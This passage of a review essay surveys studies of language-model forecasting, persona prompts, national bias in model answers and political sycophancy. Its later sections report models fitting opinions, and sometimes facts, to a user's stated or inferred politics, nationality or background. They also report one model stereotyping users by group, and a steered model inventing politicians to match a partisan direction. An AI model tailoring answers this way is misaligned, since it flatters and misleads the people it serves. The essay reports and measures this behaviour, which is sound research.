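The finding about the panel's earlier forecasts is much stronger. Hansen and colleagues think these forecasts contain knowledge that isn't in the published data, such as private insights and experience, and that the model can extract it. Paredes (2025), in a discussion of *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, asks why other forecasting methods shouldn't get the same information. A simple statistical model that starts from the experts' last median might also do well.

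Here too, the forecasts may draw on information about the outcomes, since the model's training data run to October 2023. When Hansen and colleagues asked the model to recall the past figures directly, its errors were on average 16 times as large as in its forecasts for the current quarter, so it evidently hadn't memorised the tables. But a model can learn that inflation soared in 2021 without being able to reproduce the third-quarter figure, and that would be enough to improve a forecast.

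### Telling a model that it is a superforecaster

A more popular shortcut is to tell the model that it is good at forecasting. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this along with dozens of other prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. Their 100 yes-or-no questions all resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The control prompt only asked for a probability.

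A short superforecaster persona improved the Brier score by 0.001 across four models, and a longer version improved it by 0.002 across six models, including OpenAI's o1. Neither change was statistically significant. The standard errors are around 0.005, so the tests can't rule out a gain or loss of 0.01, which is as much as Yuan and colleagues gained by averaging ten runs.

The short persona moved forecasts further from 50 percent without making them more accurate. The average distance was 13.4 points with the control prompt and 17.1 points with the persona. The identity may not be the cause, since telling the models to reason step by step had almost the same effect, at 17.2 points.

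No instruction about method beat the persona by a statistically significant margin. Asking how often similar events had happened in the past improved the score by 0.011 to 0.014, but in the main analysis this could have been chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, worsened the score by 0.030. A multi-step prompt that human superforecasters had written for an earlier benchmark worsened it by 0.023.

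A persona gives a model no information about the event, and these models had no search results. Some questions were also close to coin tosses, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week, so skill could do little to improve those forecasts. Newer models with access to news might make better use of a superforecaster's habits, but they also reason at length without being told to, which leaves a persona with less to add.

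### Panels of personas and panels of models

A panel of personas might forecast better than the default even if no single persona does. Aitchison and colleagues use an identity in which the benefit of averaging a panel equals the variance of its members' forecasts.

The figures from the European survey show how little 2,368 personas contribute. For the next year's inflation, their standard deviation was 0.041 points, which gives a variance of 0.0017. An average miss of 0.95 points implies a squared error of at least 0.9. Averaging the whole panel therefore improves on a typical persona by about 0.2 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.243, the human panel gains up to 6 percent in the same way. (Both panels' published errors are for medians rather than averages, so these figures are approximate.)

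Adding more members doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. If every member's error has variance v, and any two members' errors have correlation r, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, the variance of the average approaches v × r but never falls below it. With a correlation of 0.95, averaging even thousands of personas removes at most 5 percent of the variance. Averaging just two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 removes 25 percent.

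Using different models is one way to make forecasting errors less similar. Aitchison and colleagues had five models forecast 113 questions and tried every way of building a team of five forecasts, with at most three from any one model. The best team took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own but was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they scored it on, so the order of importance is more reliable than the exact numbers.

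Averaging forecasts from different models doesn't always make them accurate. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to forecast questions from the prediction market Manifold without web search. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. The models shared too many errors and too much confidence for averaging to correct.

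Douven then trained a simple statistical model on older questions to decide how much weight each language model should get, which lowered the score to 0.241. The weights went mainly to models whose errors were unlike those of the others, and had almost nothing to do with how accurate each model was by itself. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so higher probabilities from them lowered the combined forecast. But the weighted forecast beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

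Choosing a panel by its record on old questions also partly rewards models for recalling outcomes from their training data. On Douven's original 208 questions, many of which resolved before some models' training data ended, the average of the small models scored 35.8 percent worse than the average of the large models. On the 94 later questions, it scored only 8.9 percent worse.

Personas do help a single model on some tasks. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, had 31 personas, from a postcolonial critic to a pirate, vote on which of two stories was more like a third. This table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 200 development examples:

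| Model | Average single persona | Vote of 31 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.0 | 60.8 |

Combining all three models' votes raised accuracy to between 75 and 76 percent, even though gpt-oss-20b was much weaker than the other two. Most of the gain came from taking many votes from a single model, and mixing models added only about one percentage point.

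Critics and other specialist personas were slightly less accurate individually than lay characters such as a taxi driver (71.0 against 71.7 percent). But their errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46), and their combined vote was slightly more accurate. This fits the contrast between the two inflation studies, because prompts for specialists often include instructions on what to look for.

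However, the task was judging stories, not forecasting. Readers can reasonably weigh plot, theme and character differently, so personas have something to disagree about. Upravitelev and colleagues also don't compare their voting arrangements with a panel of 31 repeated answers without personas, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' forecaster.

Researchers can also create disagreement by giving personas different starting positions. *Synthetic FOMC* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the 12-member committee that sets US interest rates, and gives each persona its own preferred rate and a measure of how certain it is. The members then speak in turn for two or three rounds and can respond to earlier speakers. The final decision is a weighted average of the chair's proposed rate and the committee's median. The members' initial disagreement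 comes from their starting numbers, so a researcher would have to give them all the same numbers to measure what their biographies contribute. The discussion could also make their errors more alike, because later speakers have heard the earlier arguments.

### Simulated electorates

An election can also be forecast by asking a very large panel of personas how they would vote, instead of who will win. Rohan Alexander does this for the Australian state of Victoria in *Forecasting the 2026 Victoria State Election with Silicon Sampling*. The personas are built to match the census, read news articles about the campaign and fill in complete ballots, ranking the candidates for each of 88 seats. The election is hard to predict because One Nation, a party outside the two traditional camps, has recently become popular.

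Simulated voters are attractive because they are cheap. A poll of 1,000 real people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from sampling alone, and a simulation can reduce this to almost nothing by adding voters. But adding voters doesn't reduce an error that they all share. If the model overstates one party's support by 3 points, a simulation of a million voters will still overstate it by 3 points, and the forecasts for every close seat will be biased toward that party.

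Exaggerated party loyalty causes a less obvious error. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another actually vote Labor. In a seat where the first group makes up 60 percent of voters, Labor gets 52 percent. If the model exaggerates the groups' support for Labor to 95 and 5 percent, it forecasts 59 percent for that seat. In a seat with the opposite mix, it forecasts 41 percent instead of 48. Where the groups are equal in size, the forecast is correct at 50 percent. A simulation could therefore get the statewide result right and still be far off in most seats, so one correct forecast of an evenly split election is weak evidence that the method works.

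Forecasts from simulated voters could also drift during a campaign. In Bang and colleagues' tests, an article's framing of an issue moved plain personas about six times as far as it moved real people. If voting intentions react similarly, giving the personas new headlines every week would produce swings that never happened among real voters, and the choice of articles would matter as much as the choice of personas. New parties are a further problem because the model learned about their supporters mostly from earlier elections.

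Researchers can correct the level by adjusting the simulated totals to match current polls. The forecast then comes mostly from the polls, and the personas mainly spread the result across seats. Another forecast would therefore be less useful than Alexander's main aim, which is to find out which choices systematically change the simulated result and which of them researchers should disclose.

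## National identity and estimates about other countries

Nationality, like party affiliation, can bias estimates in favour of one's own side. People tend to overrate their own country's chances and its share in joint achievements. Whether language models show a similar bias depends on where the nationality comes from, which could be the persona, the user, the language of the question or the company that built the model.

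### How people rate their own country

In *Competing national memories of World War II*, Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,338 people from 11 countries. Respondents from eight Allied countries estimated their own country's contribution to the victory, then divided 100 percent among all the Allies. This table shows the average answers for three countries, in percent:

| Country | Own estimate, asked alone | Own estimate, dividing 100 percent | Estimate by people from the other ten countries |
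|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (for the Soviet Union) | 75 | 64 | 20 |
| United States | 54 | 37 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 29 | 19 |

The shares that the eight countries claimed for themselves add up to 309 percent in the first version and 191 percent in the second. Shares of one victory can't total more than 100 percent, so people collectively overclaimed, even though nobody knows the true shares. The totals don't show whose estimates were wrong. Roediger and colleagues quote the historian Richard Overy, who wrote in 1997 that few would contest that the Soviet war effort mattered most in defeating Germany. The Russians' 64 percent could therefore be closer to the truth than the outsiders' 20 percent.

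National pride is only one possible cause. People also remember their own country's part more easily, because they learned about it at school and in films. Germans attributed 64 percent of the Axis war effort to their own country, and Japanese 47 percent, according to WashU's *National narcissism rears its head in study of WWII*. Few people today would want credit for that effort, which suggests that memory matters.

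Football fans overrate their own teams too. Pureprofile's *Infographic* on the 2026 World Cup reports a survey of 2,400 fans in eight countries, in which 72 percent of Argentines picked Argentina as the likely winner, compared with 15 percent of the whole sample. If each country supplied an eighth of the sample, only about 7 percent of the other fans chose Argentina. Brazzil's *In US and Europe Brazil Is Overwhelming Favorite* reports that 47 percent of English respondents picked England before an earlier World Cup, while bookmakers' odds implied a 12 percent chance.

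The surveys show that fans disagree about which team is the favourite, but fans' picks don't reveal by how many percentage points they inflate their own team's chances. Every English fan would pick England even if they all gave it only a 12 percent chance, as long as they gave every other team less.

In an experiment described in *Predicting World Cup results* (2008), participants gave a team a higher probability of winning its next match if the researchers had promised them money for its victory. Drawing attention to one team, with no money at stake, also raised its estimated chances, so wishful thinking may not explain the first result. A national persona could affect a model in the same way, by making one country more prominent in the text that the model continues.

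### Four places where nationality can enter

A developer can tell a model to answer as an Indian when it forecasts whether India's economy will grow by more than 6 percent next year. A user can also mention being from India or ask the question in Hindi, and the model itself may come from an American, Chinese or Indian company. Comparing DeepSeek's answers in Chinese with ChatGPT's answers in English changes both the language and the company, so it can't show which of them caused a difference.

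Wedgwood and colleagues separated some of these influences in their study of 101 values questions. They put each question in the local language with no mention of a country, then added one of three instructions. The English versions were:

- "I am from [country]."
- "Answer as if you are from [country]."
- "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?"

The table shows how far each version moved the model's answers from its default answers in English, and how much closer this brought them to real people's answers. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further from real people's.

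| Version | Size of change, four models | GPT-5.4, closer by | Claude Sonnet 4.6, closer by | Gemini 2.5 Flash, closer by | Qwen3-235B, closer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.11–0.14 | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User from the country | 0.15–0.17 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Persona from the country | 0.19–0.22 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Prediction about the country | 0.21–0.26 | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

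An answer can't get closer to the target by more than the distance it moves, so dividing the gain by the change gives the share of the movement that was toward the target. For GPT-5.4, that share was about 4 percent when the user was from the country, 16 percent with a persona and 28 percent when the model had to make a prediction. Some of the rest of the movement may be random, because the 21,008 answers work out to one per question, country, version and model.

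In all four models, assigning a persona changed answers more than stating the user's nationality did, but less than asking for a prediction did. This fits with persona prompts being ambiguous between the other two instructions. Asking for a prediction is therefore the best of the three ways to find out what people in another country think. For Claude, though, the choice of instruction made almost no difference to how closely its answers matched those of people in the country.

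The predictions were best where countries differ in familiar ways, especially in religion. They were worse on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. They also improved little on the default for Britain, Canada and the United States.

### The user's nationality

Models might flatter users by taking the side of the user's country. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented violations of international law, such as the bombing of an apartment building. Seven open models chose a legal classification for each act, rated its severity or defended one of the two countries involved. The researchers also swapped which country was the attacker and which was the target.

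The nationality test added a line at the start of the prompt describing the user as "a law student", a law student from the attacking country, or a law student from the targeted country. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the responses without seeing the added line and judged which was more favourable to the attacker.

Each pair of responses to users from the two countries scored 1 if it shifted towards the user's country, −1 if it shifted away and 0 otherwise. The net index was the average score over 256 pairs. For MiniMax-M2.7, 33 percent of pairs shifted towards the user's country and 23 percent shifted away, giving an index of about 0.1. The seven models' indexes ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and only the highest, for Qwen3.5-397B, was statistically significant.

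The responses still changed a good deal. Claude scored how much they differed in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame, giving a total from 0 to 15. The average difference between responses to users from the two countries was 2.1 to 4.2, depending on the model. But the difference was about as large, at 2.2 to 4.0, between responses to a user with a nationality and responses to the neutral law student.

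Much of this may come from the models' sensitivity to any change in the prompt rather than from nationality. Abboud and colleagues set the models to always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness but leaves the text very sensitive to the prompt. If a model gives "serious" a 41 percent chance as its next word and "grave" a 40 percent chance, any extra line in the prompt can reverse that order, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. Rewording a prompt's opening sentence, while keeping the same countries in the same roles, changed the responses substantially.

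Comparing responses with those given to the neutral law student also helps show which user causes a shift. Both Qwen3.5 models became more lenient towards the attacker when the user came from the attacking country, with indexes of 0.16 and 0.18, but no model became significantly harsher when the user came from the targeted country. A law student from an uninvolved country would have been a useful further control, because the prompt would mention a nationality without linking the user to either side.

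Researchers need several wordings of each prompt to distinguish the effect of a nationality from the effect of a few extra words, because repeating the same prompt can't average out the model's sensitivity to wording.

### The country where a model was made

The best evidence from scored forecasts concerns Chinese companies. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) found that ChatGPT's forecasts of these companies' share prices and earnings were systematically more optimistic than DeepSeek's, and significantly less accurate. This reverses the usual home bias, in which investors favour companies from their own country.

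Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in information. It was larger where American and Chinese news coverage differed more and smaller for companies also listed abroad. It disappeared when the researchers put Chinese news in the prompt. One possible reason for the optimism is that bad news about a Chinese company often appears only in Chinese.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the models differ in more than nationality. Wang, Cao and Yi's (2026) slides on the study list them as ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. R1, for example, reasons at length before it answers, and ChatGPT 4.1 doesn't. Second, either model might have learned some of the outcomes in training. The forecasts were dated June 30, 2024, according to Zhang's (2026) discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, and both models came out in 2025. However, neither weakness easily explains why Chinese news removed the gap.

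A model's developers can also introduce a national bias during post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model after it has learned from its main body of text. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compare base models with their chat versions, using three pairs of small models from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

Their 79 scenarios each describe a dispute between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace. The researchers filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They repeated each question with the countries in the opposite order, to cancel any tendency to choose the first answer.

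Bladon and Bent also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for one question and its opponent for the other, so a model that chooses China both times may just be reacting to the name. They tested 14 models in three languages and kept a scenario only if the answer flipped in at least 70 percent of the 42 combinations. Of the 79 scenarios, 31 passed. This filter could favour scenarios that provoke strong preferences, but the direction of the results stayed the same under a looser rule that kept 75.

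Preference scores are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Zero is neutral, and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, scoring −0.15. After post-training it scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

The pattern across companies is weaker than the paper's title suggests. All three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Six of the seven models moved in the expected direction, which could be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. One of the six, GLM, has a base version so unusual that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some post-training. Without GLM, five of six models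 moved in the expected direction, and the first p-value rises to 0.22.

A neutral score for a base model is also ambiguous. A small base model may be bad at following multiple-choice questions and so look neutral because it is guessing. Post-training would then reveal a preference the model had already learned from its pretraining text. Bladon and Bent acknowledge they can't rule this out.

Changing the prompt can also weaken the preference. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, it chose China about as often as the opponent, and its score fell from 2.91 to 0.84. Asking it to be as neutral as possible reduced its preference by 56 percent on one question and 36 percent on the other.

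Other tests don't show models consistently favoring their makers' countries. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave four models two countries' accounts of each of 109 historical events and asked which was correct. The Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American account over the Soviet one 64 percent of the time. A larger Qwen 2.5 model chose the American account over the Chinese one 31 percent of the time and the Chinese account 21 percent of the time, but most often called them equally correct. The researchers drafted some of the accounts with language models, so one side's account may sometimes simply have been better.

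In Abboud and colleagues' study, which included three Chinese models, responses favoured the United States over China in 76 percent of the pairs that leaned either way. But the two Qwen models were unusually uneven in scenarios involving China, and results depend heavily on the company and the question.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports more Chinese state narratives and anti-American sentiment in DeepSeek-R1's answers than in those of OpenAI's o3-mini, particularly in Chinese. The main evaluator was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which may have affected the ratings, though people also checked answers. The study rated slant, so it doesn't show whether the two models' numerical estimates would differ.

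### The language of the question

The clearest case of nationality affecting a factual estimate is in a study of air strikes. For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) selected 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds from a conflict database. They asked GPT-3.5 in each side's language how many people each strike had killed, and repeated every question 50 times.

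Estimated deaths were on average 34 percent (±11 points) lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent (±12 points) lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. An earlier version, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), reported a difference of 27 percent. The model also denied more often that the strike had happened, or described a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. Counting those answers as zero would raise the average difference to more than 50 percent.

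GPT-3.5's estimates in both Hebrew and Arabic were well above the death tolls in Arabic news reports, which roughly matched the database. If those sources are right, even the lower estimates in Hebrew, the attacker's language, were too high, though they were closer to the actual tolls than the estimates in Arabic.

Because the Arabic reports matched the international ones, exaggerated reporting of individual strikes can't explain the high numbers. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model failed to connect a strike with its own death toll and instead used a figure from a better-known attack or a cumulative count. Deadly attacks get more coverage in the victims' language, so the substituted figures are higher in that language. A model can therefore give biased numbers even when news reports about the event are accurate. One explanation for people's claims about the war, that some examples come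 to mind more readily than others, would then also apply to the model.

This explanation rests largely on the poor recall of GPT-3.5, an early model. Steinert and Kazenwadel saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict, but GPT-4 is now old too. Current models recall more and can search the web, which should help with well-documented strikes. But searching may not remove the gap if a question in Hebrew leads the model to Hebrew sources. A new test could compare answers with and without search, and then give the model the same reports in both languages.

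Bladon and Bent more recently studied judgements rather than numbers. When they translated the scenarios and questions into French, the French model Mistral went from disfavouring France (−1.46) to slightly favouring it (0.45). Chinese had less consistent effects, making five of the seven chat models more favourable to China but Qwen less so, from 2.91 to 1.92. On average, Chinese shifted the chat models hardly more than their base versions (p = 0.66), so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that models adopt the point of view of a language's speakers when prompted in that language.

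Bladon and Bent also translated the scenario and the question separately. Mistral's score for China was −3.02 with both in English and −0.07 with both in Chinese. Translating only the scenario produced nearly the whole change, and translating only the question raised the score to −1.09, about two thirds of the full change. Bladon and Bent concluded from the scenario result that the language of the question hardly matters, even though the question-only result suggests otherwise. In English, Mistral gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9 percent, so its scores are less reliable than the other models' scores.

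### National personas and forecasts

A strong enough persona can override a model's default answers about disputed history. Salnikov and colleagues told four models, "You are a Chinese patriot." In disputes between China and the United States, GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese account 95 percent of the time, up from 19 percent. The other three chose it at least 93 percent of the time.

The next sentence of the prompt, however, told the models to answer from the Chinese perspective, so they may have been following that instruction. The word "patriot" also implies loyalty to a country as well as nationality. The result shows that models can take a country's side when asked, but not how they would answer as an ordinary Chinese person or whether a Chinese diplomat persona would give a different probability of a naval clash.

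*Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) tested whether 22 models changed their verdicts on true and false financial claims when the prompt assigned them a region and a type of investor. Scenarios in mainland China and the wider Asia-Pacific region generally made the models more sceptical, and American scenarios made them more accepting. The truth of a claim doesn't depend on who is investing, so these shifts can cause errors. Each scenario combined a region with a type of investor, so the effect of nationality alone remains unknown.

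No published study appears to give a model different national personas, ask it for probabilities of international events and score them against what happened. Cao and colleagues scored forecasts about companies, but they compared models rather than personas. The other studies measure values, legal arguments or judgements about who was right, and a model can judge a country to be in the right while giving it a low probability of winning.

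Part of such a study could be done before the outcomes are known. Suppose an American persona gives the United States a 60 percent chance of winning a trade case against China, and a Chinese persona gives China a 70 percent chance. Only one side can win, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 100 percent. If both personas had the same news in the same language, the extra 30 points would be a sign of national bias, as the Allies' 309 percent was.

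## The identity of the user, stated or guessed

A model without a persona can still tailor its answers to the user, because prompts often reveal something about the user's identity. Abboud and colleagues found that a user's nationality had little effect on which side models took in legal disputes. Political identity has a much larger effect, at least on questions of opinion.

Two parts of training probably produce this. First, a model learns to continue text, and a conversation with a conservative tends to continue differently from one with a progressive. Later, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to produce the kind they rank highly. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. This encourages sycophancy, a tendency to fit answers to what the user seems to want.

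In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, voters' remarks alone changed ChatGPT's answers, even though the voters didn't name a party. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, that corresponds to partisan identity. When they pushed the activity along that direction, the model reversed its political stances and sometimes invented politicians and organisations to match. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, but it may represent partisan language in general rather than the user's identity.

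### One sentence about the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) the same political questions and changed only a sentence about the person asking. Each model first answered 1,643 questions from three political questionnaires, with no information about the asker. It then answered 587 of these questions in six versions each. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses in total. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another used the same wording but made the asker a progressive Democrat.

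The main results cover the 500 survey questions on which real Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each one, Törnberg and Schimmel checked which party's answers the model's answer was closer to. In a follow-up on 30 of the most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The first column of figures gives the range across models, and the second gives the average:

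| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats' | Asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence cut the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model, and the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. For a conservative asker, all six models gave answers closer to those of Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest. Repeated runs gave similar results, so the models' random choice of words doesn't explain the shifts.

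Nearly all of these are opinion questions, such as whether the rich pay too much tax, so the results don't show that any of the models would give a conservative user a different figure for the unemployment rate.

### Why the conservative cue had more effect

The models may simply have had more room to move right. If a model already sides with Democrats on 75 percent of questions, a progressive cue can raise that share by at most 25 points, while a conservative cue can lower it by up to 75. A rise from 75 to 89 percent is 56 percent of the largest possible rise, and a fall from 75 to 30 percent is 60 percent of the largest possible fall. By this measure, the two cues may be about equally strong.

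Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far answers moved towards those of the asker's party. By this measure, the conservative cue had eight times the effect of the progressive cue, but that ratio is unstable because the progressive effect is close to zero. When they averaged four runs, the progressive cue did not move answers any closer to Democrats' answers.

The measure can also miss movement to the left. Suppose Democrats average 2 on a five-point scale and Republicans average 4. A model whose answer shifts from 3 to 1 has moved two points left but is still one point from the Democratic average. This could explain why the share of Democratic-leaning answers rose while the average distance from Democrats hardly changed.

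Alternatively, the models may have read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to give a conservative view, rather than as a description of the user. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes but doubt it is the whole explanation. They would expect a model with firm left-wing views to resist such an instruction, but the models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80).

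This argument is weak. With only six models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. Models that were only following instructions would also produce this pattern, because if every model ends up at the same conservative position, the one that started furthest left has moved furthest.

A more informative version of the prompt introduced the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, without asking for anyone's view "as" a conservative. Answers still moved right, though less far. A matching sentence about a progressive think tank had little effect. At least part of the shift therefore seems to be a response to who is asking.

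Not every study finds that models accommodate conservatives more than liberals. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 13 of 15 models followed a liberal user's cue more readily than a conservative's, although the difference was often small and each estimate is based on only about 100 samples.

Timoneda found that the direction depends on the product. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user, Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time, without adopting their views, and almost never answered anyone else. Discarding refusals would hide that difference. The pattern can also change between releases, since Grok 3 accommodated liberals on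 abortion and Grok 4.3 did not.

### Whether the default answer is neutral

If models adapt to the asker, their default answers may reflect a guess about who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. They suggest that the models' usual left-wing lean is partly sycophancy, because the models predict that such a person wants left-leaning answers.

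The models' own descriptions only partly support this. They rated the default asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the centre. They did describe this asker as wanting the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, but a model might do so because it would rate that answer correct whoever is asking.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this more directly by replacing the imagined academic with an "ordinary American answering a survey", a retiree or a student doing homework for a civics class. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary American and the retiree moved answers away from Democrats' by about 0.03 on average, and the student made no difference. The conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. Most of the lean therefore remains when the asker is an ordinary person, which suggests that it comes mainly from the models. GPT-5 is a partial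 exception, since the ordinary American moved its answers by 0.14.

So the default isn't halfway between the parties, but the right standard for a factual estimate or a forecast is accuracy. If Democrats are right about last year's inflation and Republicans are wrong, an accurate model will agree with the Democrats, and moving it towards the middle would make it less accurate.

### Ideology, other traits and assigned personas

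In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) combined ideology, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 short user biographies, then asked models about contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In the eight models with enough data, liberal and conservative users got answers 0.61 to 1.48 points apart on a five-point scale, while the other traits made little difference.

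The two closed models in this comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, had the smallest gaps, at 0.61 and 0.68. The researchers left out a third closed model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because it gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the biography prompts and failed more often for conservative users.

Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across all ten models, answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average. Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. A Democrat and a Republican who ask for the same forecast in their own words may therefore give the model different political cues without stating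 their politics.

A user's claimed expertise may matter more than their politics. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, all 15 models followed an expert's cue more often than a novice's, by 42 to 72 percentage points. This may be reasonable, since an expert is more likely to be right.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated a user's identity from their stated opinion. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items about policy. Some prompts included a profile of the user's political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", some included an opinion written in the first person, and some included both. A panel of other models scored the comments from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

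An identity alone was enough to move every model towards the views it associated with that group. But the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). These were the gaps between responses to right-leaning and left-leaning users:

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

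The negative figure means that Kimi's answers moved away from the user's opinion. When a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, they moved 6.9 points to the right. A test that used only stated opinions would make Kimi look resistant to sycophancy, even though it was stereotyping its users. However, the profiles describe each group's politics as well as its demographics, so they gave the models more information than a label alone.

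Fu and colleagues also assigned five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona explained 11 to 25 percent of the variation in the models' positions, but at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far a user moved them. This suggests that the effects of the persona and the user's identity roughly add. If a left-wing persona moves an answer 4 points left and a conservative user moves it 3 points right, the answer ends up about 1 point left of the default. A persona in the system prompt is therefore unlikely to prevent the user's politics from influencing a model's answers, at least on questions of opinion.

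### Changed facts and changed emphasis

Models' answers seem to change less with the user's politics on well-established facts than on matters of opinion. In Timoneda's study, five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism regardless of who was asking, while Grok shifted somewhat towards the views of climate sceptics when responding to them. All six adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the other five could adapt but didn't on climate change or Nazism.

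Language models from several generations ago got facts wrong more often for some users. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises an experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B read a short biography of the user, then answered questions with known answers about science and common misconceptions. All three were less accurate for users who had less education, spoke weaker English or came from outside the United States.

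Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used more natural cues. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added one question to the end of each. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. All required a yes or no except the salary questions, which required a number. The researchers had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer, then compared the answers by the users' age, gender, ethnicity and other traits.

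Because the models could reply only with a number, "yes" or "no", any change was in the answers themselves, not their tone. Older users got more conservative answers to the political questions than younger users did. For some groups and subjects, answers differed significantly on more than half of the questions.

The average effects were small, though. With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Gender and ethnicity shifted the political answers by about 0.1 or less in log-odds, or at most about 2.5 percentage points for a model undecided between yes and no. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes", so many of these shifts wouldn't change the answer a user sees.

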